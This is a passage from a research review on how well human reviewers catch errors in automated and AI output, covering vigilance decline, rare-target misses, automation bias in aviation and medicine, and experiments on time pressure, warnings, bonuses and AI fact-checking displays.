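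McCarley and Yamani (2021) solved this by varying the strength of the signal. They plotted the share of "yes" answers against signal strength, which gives an S-shaped curve, and compared the curves from early and late in the session. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they say yes. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because people who aren't paying attention miss even obvious signals.

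They found all three changes. Later work has given more support to the stricter criterion and the lapses than to the loss of sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2022) applied the method to data from 553 people and found that lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar result in a preregistered replication. Gyles and colleagues judge that the stricter criterion accounts for most of the drop in detection.

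The curves show how performance changed, but they don't fully establish why, because a lapse could come from boredom or from depleted attention. The stricter criterion is harder for the depletion theory to explain, since a person whose attention is depleted has no obvious reason to require more evidence.

### Is fatigue a capacity limit?

A capacity limit, as defined earlier, covers only the errors a reviewer would still make when rested, so misses that disappear after a break do not count, whichever theory is right. But the theories differ on how much careful review one person can do in a day.

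If attention declines however much people want to continue, each reviewer can review carefully for only a fixed number of hours, and only rest, shorter shifts or more reviewers will help. If people disengage because the work is dull or unrewarded, missed errors are largely a problem of incentives and job design. An employer might get more hours of careful review from the same people by varying the work or rewarding them for the errors they catch. If reviewers miss errors because they have learned that errors are rare, they may still flag too few when rested and well paid.

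In the clock experiments, a telephone call in the middle of the watch improved detection, so Shalev goes too far in concluding from them that sustaining performance over long periods is beyond human capacity. The evidence fits better with people becoming more reluctant to report signals and their minds wandering more often, while their ability to recognise a signal changes less.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long-term use of AI erodes the skills that people need to oversee it. This loss would be slower than fatigue, but it would lower reviewers' capacity itself, and a short break would not reverse it. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, some of which concern tasks such as essay writing, so it does not establish how fast reviewing skill declines.

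### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in simulated baggage images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

Wolfe and Van Wert later explained the higher miss rate for rare targets with two thresholds. The criterion determines how much evidence a person needs before reporting a target, and the quitting threshold determines how long the person searches before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner.

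The evidence for the change in criterion is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between rare targets and targets that appeared about half the time. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter for rare targets, a very large difference, while sensitivity did not change consistently. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data.

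A stricter criterion can be reasonable. Take an invented reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 who checks 1,000 items, of which 10 are faulty:

| Criterion (c) | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 105 |
| 0.7 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 25 |

The stricter criterion nearly triples the misses but avoids about 80 false alarms. It therefore does less harm overall unless a missed fault is more than about 43 times as harmful as a false alarm. A miss may well be that harmful in cancer screening or airport security, and then a criterion that minimises the number of mistakes is the wrong one.

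The evidence for early quitting comes from eye-tracking studies. People often never look directly at the rare target, and when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it than they would a common one. More than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss are in areas they did not look at, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. So people miss rare targets both because they stop looking and because they fail to recognise what they see. Early quitting alone would probably reduce measured sensitivity, as leaving items unread does, but Caruso and colleagues found no consistent reduction.

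Mind-wandering may contribute too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of trials for some people and 50% for others, and after a quarter of the trials the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the statistical comparisons, the rarity of the targets did not help predict misses once mind-wandering was taken into account.

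Dewis and colleagues don't attribute the whole effect to mind-wandering. When the target was absent, people whose minds had wandered took longer to say so, whereas people who rarely saw targets answered faster. Mind-wandering therefore can't explain why people give up sooner when targets are rare. The researchers also measured mind-wandering without manipulating it, so something else could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

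Ability affects how well people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that five traits, including visual working memory and accuracy when targets are common, together explained more than half of the variation between people. But Goodhew and Edwards (2024), in *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age*, found that older people's performance declined less when targets became rare. Since mental processing generally slows with age, slow processing is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline.

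### Feedback and bursts of frequent targets

Earlier studies found similar effects in radiologists and airport security officers, and Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in the size of the shift.

When targets are rare, telling people after every answer whether they were right makes the shift larger. Most of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing next time. Lyu and colleagues observed this among novices and experts looking for cancerous blood cells. When such cells were rare, participants' criterion became much stricter with feedback but did not change significantly without it. Many real reviewers never get immediate feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may exaggerate the effect.

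Feedback can help people find rare targets if it makes targets seem more common. Wolfe and colleagues inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches of rare targets without feedback. People became more willing to report a target, and remained so after the burst ended. Kunar and colleagues used exaggerated feedback about misses in a simulated mammography task, and people became so willing to report cancer that their usual bias against reporting it reversed. These methods change people's criterion for reporting a target, so they also increase false alarms.

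Seeded errors could work in the same way for reviewers of AI output, even without a bonus, because they make errors seem more common. They may still work less well than adding a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting known cancers among breast scans did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each scan.

### From displays to text and code

The clock task most closely resembles watching an AI agent's activity live, because events appear and vanish at a pace the machine sets and nearly all are harmless. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested something similar in a flight simulation, where people monitored an automated engine system that failed once in 30 minutes. When they also had to steer and manage fuel, more of them noticed the failure if it happened in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. When monitoring was their only task, they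 noticed early and late failures equally well.

Reading a document or a change to a program is different because the text stays on the screen and readers set their own pace. The psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the early research and concluded that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. Readers whose minds wander can reread the paragraph if they notice the lapse and have time.

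Performance also declines less consistently on tasks that depend on meaning than on tasks that depend on seeing or hearing a faint signal. Gyles and colleagues asked 180 people to act as security officers for a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit numbers and had to press a key if the set as a whole looked like malicious activity, which tended to produce higher numbers. One set in five was malicious. After 12 minutes, which is far shorter than a working day, the hit rate had fallen by only about one percentage point. Lapses had risen from 5% to 7% of trials, but people had also become better at estimating the average of the numbers, which partly made up for the lapses. In the group's earlier work with visual signals, performance had clearly declined over a session of the same length.

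Longer experiments suggest that workload affects how well people sustain attention. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, published a study in which 48 men watched a simulated air-traffic display for two hours. Those with 16 aircraft on the screen took longer to notice signals as the session went on, mostly because very long delays became more common, while those with 4 or 8 showed no decline. Records from real shifts are harder to interpret because the cases that arrive late in the day may differ from the early ones unless the order is random.

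The low-prevalence effect is more likely to carry over to text and code, because it depends heavily on what people expect, and a reviewer who has approved 200 sound answers will expect the next one to be sound. But rarer faults could also lead reviewers to flag more, because people who sort items into categories without feedback often widen a category when it becomes rarer. A reviewer who checks chatbot answers for rudeness might start to flag curt answers once the insulting ones have disappeared. This is much less likely with a clear-cut fault, such as a wrong date.

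Direct evidence from reviewers of AI output is still limited. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports signs of habituation in AI code review, where the approval rate followed a steady trend without sudden jumps. The researchers also expected the language of reviewers' comments to deteriorate, but it did not. The trend in approvals could reflect fatigue, growing trust or better code, and so could the fall in blocked commands over long coding sessions.

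*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) collected AI users' own accounts of how they check its output. They described checking less when the stakes were low, time was short or the task bored them, which sounds like a choice. Some also described a drop in attention that they had not noticed at the time, which sounds more like a lapse. Users adjusted their checking to how much confidence they had in the AI. Mackworth's experiments had no equivalent, because his watchers had no automated signal of whether the pointer had skipped.

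## Experiments in which the AI's suggestion is wrong

People who review AI output usually see the AI's answer before they have one of their own. To measure its effect, experimenters deliberately give reviewers wrong suggestions and count how many follow them. The count alone doesn't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused, because some people would have made the same mistakes without them.

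A better design has each person judge an item alone, then see the suggestion and judge it again. Inability can't explain a switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Researchers who study computer advice in medicine call this switch a *negative consultation*. Goddard, whose doctoral thesis reviews 74 studies of how people use automated advice, considers it the clearest measure of automation bias.

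In a 2012 journal article, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reported that people gave up a correct decision for wrong advice, called a negative consultation, in 6% to 11% of cases. This appears to be a share of all the cases people judged, including those where the advice was right. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* likewise cites a study of a diagnostic system in which clinicians did this in 6% of cases. But a negative consultation can happen only when the person starts out right and the advice is wrong. If one case in five meets both conditions, a rate of 6% means that people gave up 30% of the correct decisions they could have lost, and 11% means they gave up 55%.

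Deferring to the AI can be sensible even if it sometimes means giving up a right answer. Suppose a reviewer answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, the AI does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In every 100 cases, they will disagree on 26 on average, and the AI will be right in 18 of those. A reviewer with nothing else to go on should therefore always adopt the AI's answer. This raises the reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 90%, but it produces negative consultations in 8% of cases, well within the published range, and the reviewer catches none of the AI's errors.

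The design can also mislead because a right first answer may be a lucky guess, and some people change their minds on a second look without any advice. A control group that answered twice without a suggestion would show how often this happens, but Goddard notes that studies often report negative consultations only incidentally and don't control for such effects. The design may also underestimate the influence of suggestions in ordinary work, where the suggestion comes first. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, cite evidence that people rely on an AI more if they see its recommendation before forming a view. Researchers have also used the two-answer design with pathologists under time pressure.

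### Omission and commission errors in the cockpit

Much of the early research was on aviation. Researchers called the two forms of automation bias *commission errors* (following a wrong recommendation) and *omission errors* (missing something the machine failed to flag).

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and it was usually but not always right. The others monitored the instruments themselves. Students with the computer responded to only 59% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it responded to 97% of the same events, which shows that students were able to notice them. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed it 65% of the time, even though their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

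Trained pilots make similar errors. In a 1997 study by Mosier and colleagues that Goddard summarises, the omission rate was 55%. In a 1992 simulator study, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and explained both kinds of error by attention. Experts and novices alike monitor a machine less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. This fits the engine-monitoring experiment described earlier, where the result depended on whether people had extra tasks. Skitka and colleagues put more weight on effort, arguing in a passage quoted in *Black Box Warning* that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence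 or think hard about it. A lighter workload should help if attention is the main problem, and rewarding people for checking should help if effort is. Under either explanation, people may still be able to find the error.

### Radiologists and false grades

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes the design and results of an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the radiologists confidence in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% to 46% when it was wrong.

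The study did not measure how well the radiologists graded the images without a suggestion, so the fall reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the loss of help from right ones.

A simple model gives rough estimates of how often radiologists follow the AI and how often their own grades are right. Suppose a radiologist follows a share f of the suggestions, whether right or wrong, and otherwise relies on their own grade, which is right with probability u. Accuracy is then f + (1 − f)u when the suggestion is right and (1 − f)u when it is wrong. Subtracting the second from the first gives f, and either formula then gives u.

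| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Implied share of suggestions followed (f) | Implied accuracy alone (u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

On these assumptions, wrong suggestions lowered the inexperienced group's accuracy from 49% to 20%, about half of the apparent 60-point fall. The rest came from losing the help of right suggestions. The estimates would be inaccurate if the radiologists could partly tell right suggestions from wrong ones, or if the images with wrong suggestions were harder to grade. If the model is roughly right, the very experienced radiologists were both better at grading and less inclined to follow the suggestion. Skill may protect against automation bias, in which case ability and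 automation bias are not entirely separate causes.

### How many errors would have happened anyway

Goddard combined four healthcare studies that did have comparison groups. In three, people read heart tracings with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated or handwritten drug orders. When the computer was wrong, people who used it decided wrongly 54% of the time, compared with 42% in the comparison groups. The computer's errors raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, but most of the wrong decisions would probably have happened without the computer.

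An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews tested omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers could clearly find many of the cancers that they missed with the AI, but the study was small and included far more AI errors than normal screening would.

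In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays, first alone and then with an AI's heatmap and diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5%. It fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers. These are net changes for each group, so we can't tell from them how many individual answers went from right to wrong. Participants working alone averaged only 52% on yes-or-no questions, so many of their right first answers may have been guesses.

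At the other extreme, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used a task that almost anyone could do. People looked at invented tissue samples and judged whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly, but always gave the wrong answer when 60% of the cells were dark. In one experiment, people who worked alone misjudged 4% of those samples, while people who had the AI misjudged 32%, although both groups had read a warning that AI can be wrong.

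The next table compares these results. Its last column assumes that people who would go wrong alone would also go wrong with the AI.

| Task | Errors alone | Errors when the AI or computer is wrong | Share of the latter that would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays (Rainey and colleagues) | 37.7% | 42.5% | 89% |
| Heart tracings and drug orders (Goddard) | 42% | 54% | 78% |
| Cancers the AI missed (Sánchez) | 29% | 61% | 48% |
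| Tissue samples (Vicente and Matute) | 4% | 32% | 13% |
| Flight events the computer missed (Skitka and colleagues) | 3% | 41% | 7% |

In the easy tasks, automation bias accounts for nearly all the errors. In the X-ray and heart-tracing studies, removing the AI's suggestion would have prevented only a minority of the errors. The remaining errors cannot be used to measure the capacity limit, because people may work in poor conditions even without AI. Rainey and colleagues' participants saw the images one at a time, and many used a mobile phone. Better screens or more information might have prevented some of the errors they made without AI.

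Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* discusses three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. The civil servants in the third study were less likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to take advice, and a human colleague's draft could mislead a reviewer in a similar way.

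### Why some clinicians reject wrong advice

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 physicians in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommended doses, chose again, and said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give those doses automatically. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

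The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also counts cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. Eye tracking of 19 of the physicians showed that they looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but did not look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor. They may already have known enough to reject the advice, since they had just examined the patient and chosen a dose.

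Clinicians did much worse in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). In this study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 short case descriptions with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. The AI's recommendation was wrong in 11 of the cases, and the clinicians accepted half of these wrong recommendations (374 of 748). After each case they gained or lost points and learned whether the AI had been right, so they had many chances to learn how unreliable it was. Rejecting every recommendation would have earned a higher score than accepting them all.

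Signal detection theory helps to compare the two studies. Counting the rejection of wrong advice as a hit and the rejection of sound advice as a false alarm gives these figures:

| Study | Wrong advice rejected | Sound advice rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | 83% | 29% | 1.51 | −0.20 |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 50% | 16% | 0.98 | 0.49 |

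The intensive-care physicians were better than the second group at telling unsafe advice from safe advice, and much readier to reject advice of either kind. With the physicians' criterion and its own sensitivity, the second group would have rejected 75% of the wrong recommendations, but also 39% of the sound ones. With the physicians' sensitivity and its own criterion, it would have rejected 60% of the wrong ones. Readiness to reject advice therefore accounts for more of the gap than sensitivity does. The comparison is rough because the studies pooled different people and used different tasks, and doctors don't agree on a single correct dose for sepsis.

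The tasks also differed in difficulty. Festor and colleagues used extreme doses as the unsafe advice, put no time pressure on the physicians, and asked them about a treatment decision from their own field. Choudhury and colleagues asked participants, most of them nurses, to assess diagnoses, and did not test how well they would have done without the AI. Some participants may have accepted a wrong diagnosis because they did not know the right one.

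Before they learned which recommendations were wrong, the nurses and physicians trusted the wrong ones less than the right ones, by an average of 0.77 points on a seven-point scale. So they had some sense that something was wrong. In terms of the four steps in catching an error, some of them may have partly recognised a fault without acting on it. The averages can't show how often this happened, because the people who distrusted a recommendation may not be the ones who accepted it.

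Other specialists have shown more independence from AI advice. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified images with an AI's advice. They relied on the advice more when it was right than when it was wrong, but mostly trusted their own judgment.

Ziadeh and Knoche found a similar pattern in their survey of studies of AI explanations. Nine studies reported automation bias and four did not. Most of the nine had used paid online workers with no stake in the task, or had given experts work unlike their own. The few that tested experts on familiar work found much weaker bias, and all four studies that found no bias had also tested experts on familiar work. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. Experts doing familiar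 work have better reasons to try, but they also know more, so the comparison doesn't separate motivation from ability. Experts can also show automation bias on a familiar kind of task, as the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study did.

### Do warnings and training help?

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. A 2025 trial that Sánchez reviews gives this some support. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either a language model's ordinary suggestions for six cases or suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six. The physicians could choose whether to consult the model. Those with the faulty version reasoned less accurately, so the course did not fully protect them. Because they had all taken it, the trial can't show whether untrained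 physicians would have done worse. It also had no group without the model, so, as with the mammograms, some of the difference may come from losing good advice.

Vicente and Matute tested the effect of warnings. In their first experiment, people who were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the samples that the AI mislabelled. The error rate on those samples was 20% for people told that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and 29% for people given no figure. The two messages contain the same information, but only the one that mentioned errors made a statistically significant difference, and only in the later trials. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors from about 30% to 17%.

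The third experiment repeated the general warning with new participants, and this time it made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned participants made errors on 32% of the mislabelled samples, and unwarned participants on 35%. When the experimenters switched the AI off, the error rate fell to 15% in the warned group and 24% in the unwarned group, compared with 6% among people who had worked alone throughout. The unwarned group still made significantly more errors than the people who had worked alone, which suggests that they had learned the AI's mistake and continued to make it. A reviewer who spends months with a biased system could therefore become worse at noticing its bias, even when judging items alone.

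Ignorance of the AI's error rate does not explain why people followed its suggestions. In the first experiment, people who were not told this rate estimated afterwards that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true rate of 17%, yet they made the most errors. They could have checked each sample by looking at it. In the third experiment, participants received £1.30 for a task that took about 13 minutes, so they had little reason to check carefully. Vicente and Matute also suggest that, outside the laboratory, people may follow an AI against their own judgment because they fear blame if they contradict it and are wrong.

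## Experiments that vary time and information

People who accept a wrong suggestion may have had too little time to check it, or nothing to check it against. Experimenters have tested both explanations by varying how much time or evidence reviewers had and counting how many wrong suggestions they accepted.

### Pathologists against the clock

Before a laboratory tests the DNA of a tumour, a pathologist (a doctor who studies tissue samples) estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If there are too few, the test can miss a mutation. Pathologists estimate by eye because counting cells takes too long for routine work, and their estimates often differ.

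In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to make such estimates for 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's help. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, ten of the images had a ten-second countdown.

An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 judgments made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert whose own estimate had been correct changed it to an incorrect one after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. Half of these negative consultations happened under the countdown and half without it, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. In another 29 judgments, a correct AI estimate led an expert to correct a wrong one.

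Time pressure may have made the errors larger. In the 38 negative consultations, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so this gap could easily arise by chance. There is stronger evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the AI. Across all judgments, average reliance was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), and the difference was statistically significant.

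Even that difference may not be entirely due to the AI. The scale compares an expert's two estimates of the same image, and any change between them can count as reliance. People rarely give the same number twice, and they are probably less consistent when they hurry. An expert who said 24% in the first round and 27% in the second might therefore have crossed the threshold without any advice. The study had no control group to show how often this happens.

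Lack of time explains only a little of the experts' inaccuracy. Working alone, they were off by an average of 15.3 points with the countdown and 13.6 without it. Ten seconds is not very short for an estimate that pathologists normally make at a glance. Rosbach and colleagues also note that time pressure in hospitals comes from the number of cases waiting rather than from a timer.

### Why time pressure can increase or reduce reliance

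Time pressure had a larger effect in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). In its main experiment, 316 people played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by working through a set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. Those who saw the recommendation from the start accepted 41% of the poor recommendations without an on-screen timer and 59% with one. Their average time per alien was 76 seconds without the timer and 41 with it.

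Other participants had to choose a medicine themselves before they saw the recommendation. In this group, the timer raised acceptance of poor recommendations only from 36% to 44%.

The timer turned red after 60 seconds, but people could keep working on the puzzle. In an earlier experiment, the same people worked with and without the timer in turn, and their acceptance of poor recommendations did not differ significantly. After working with the timer, they kept much the same pace without it. A longer deadline alone may therefore not slow down reviewers who have learned to hurry.

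In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 participants to predict whether students would pass a course. Participants could not save time by hurrying, because they had to wait until the time for each student was up. On eight of the 36 test items, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. People rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The extra time did not make them more suspicious in general, since they disagreed with the AI on only about 10% of the other items however long they had.

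Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found the opposite effect. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time to make the final decision. The effect of more time before the first answer depended on the task.

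The order of events probably explains much of this disagreement. When time is short, the easiest option is to keep the existing answer. That is the AI's answer if it was on the screen from the start, or the reviewers' own if they answered first, because changing it would require time to consider the AI's. For reviewers who answered first, time pressure therefore protects against wrong advice but also stops them from benefiting from right advice. When Swaroop and colleagues' participants answered first, they were under pressure both before and after they saw the recommendation, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out. The pathologists also gave their own answers first, but two weeks earlier, so in the second round the AI's estimate was the one in front of them.

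Reliance can also increase because hurried reviewers know less. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants said whether the two photos showed the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its advice improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces for only 2 seconds, but in all conditions accuracy fell when the system was wrong. The time limit also limited participants' information, because they could not look at the faces again to check the system's verdict. Someone who barely saw the faces has good reason to defer to such an accurate system.

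Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of each image people looked at. Their 45 participants searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives by moving a small window across each image with a mouse. Those with 5 seconds per bag performed worse than those with 10, and they uncovered less of the image when the bag contained no weapon. Part of the difference in performance may come from the scoring, because failing to answer in time counted as answering "no weapon". But lack of time clearly affected how much people looked at, and looking at the item is the first step in catching an error.

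### When extra time brings no improvement

In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues tried to divide limited time better. They gave one group 25 seconds for predictions the AI was unsure about and 10 seconds for the rest. A comparison group had about 18 seconds for every item. The participants knew three facts about each student that the AI lacked, so they had some chance of noticing its mistakes.

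When the AI was unsure and wrong, the group with 25 seconds answered 37.5% of items correctly, compared with 36.4% for the group with 18 seconds. At the rate found in the first experiment, the extra seven seconds should have added about seven percentage points. People who had 25 seconds but saw no AI prediction answered 61.8% of the same items correctly, so hiding the prediction would have raised accuracy on these items far more than the extra time did.

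Extra time may have helped in the first experiment because the AI's errors were artificial. The researchers had reversed correct predictions, so the facts about the student usually pointed to the right answer. Real mistakes are more likely when those facts are misleading, and studying them for longer may not help. Experiments with planted errors could therefore exaggerate the benefit of extra time.

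Another group had the same 25 and 10 seconds and also saw a label showing whether the AI's confidence was low or high. When the AI was unsure and wrong, this group answered correctly 43.8% of the time, significantly more than the groups without the label. They may have used the extra time better because they knew which predictions to doubt. But no group had the label without the extra time, so the label alone may have produced the whole improvement.

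### Ten ways to present a fact-check

A much larger Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), examined what reviewers should see. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Reviewers from an online work platform judged whether each sentence was accurate, and they could use the web to check.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

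Reviewers working alone judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and the AI judged 87.7%. But the AI was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Jain and colleagues asked whether it could still help people judge those sentences.

They divided reviewers into ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people in each:

- One group worked without the AI.
- One saw its web searches and their results.
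- One saw the search results and the quotations it had selected as evidence.
- Six saw different combinations of the evidence with the AI's reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence.
- One saw two opposing cases from the AI, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

Only the group that saw the search results and the selected evidence did significantly better overall than the group without the AI. The next table compares these two groups with a group that also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

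| What reviewers saw | Correct on all 280 sentences | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% figure follows from the other two in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. Adding the reasoning and verdicts gave reviewers the most help when the AI was right, but made them about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong. Reviewers who saw the AI's verdict with only a confidence score also did significantly worse than the unaided group on the AI's mistakes. Those who saw the verdict alone did somewhat worse, but not significantly.

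Reviewers who saw only the evidence did slightly better than the unaided group even when the AI was wrong, but the difference was not significant. The AI can reach a wrong verdict from a sound quotation, and a reviewer who sees only the quotation may still draw the right conclusion.

The unaided reviewers had access to such quotations but lacked the time, effort or skill to find them. Yet reviewers took longer per sentence with every form of AI help, including the evidence display, than without it. They took longest with the search results alone, which brought no significant gain in accuracy. Extra time therefore cannot fully explain why the selected evidence helped, and picking out the relevant passage must also have mattered.

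The overall gain from the evidence display is less certain than its p-value of 0.023 suggests. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 2% of such comparisons, but the study compared nine displays with the unaided group. If none of the displays had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance that at least one would have a p-value this low.

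### Sending reviewers only the doubtful sentences

Jain and colleagues also combined the AI's verdicts with the reviewers'. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, and used the majority vote of several reviewers for the other 280 sentences. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate on the full set. The combination was 89.3% accurate with votes from unaided reviewers, and 91.3% accurate with votes from a later group who saw the selected evidence.

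This saves scarce review time, because people need to judge only 15% of the sentences. But based on the figures, the AI gave about 236 wrong verdicts, about 125 of them on sentences where it was confident. Reviewers would never see those sentences, so they couldn't correct the errors even with more skill, time or motivation. The choice of 62% may also make the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers picked it using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

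Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice rather than the evidence display. The unaided votes came from the study's first round, while the later group was open to people who had already taken part.

### A bonus for accuracy

Some reviewers could earn a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right. Among unaided reviewers, accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, but the difference was not significant. The bonus also did not raise accuracy among reviewers who saw the selected evidence.

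People who could earn the bonus spent longer on each sentence, so it seems to have changed their behaviour. It might have had a larger effect if it had been easier to earn. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time and judges 36 sentences, about the average number in the main comparison, would reach 80% only about one time in nine.

On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unaided accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. These sentences were harder for people as well as for the AI, and extra effort may have been more useful on them. The gain cannot mean that reviewers resisted the AI's influence, because this group never saw its verdicts. It was also barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Given the small change overall, accuracy on the remaining sentences must have fallen slightly, from 71.3% to about 70%.

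The bonus did not eliminate over-reliance on the AI, although earlier research had found that higher pay could reduce it. Among people who could earn the bonus, those who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on cases the AI got wrong than those who worked alone.

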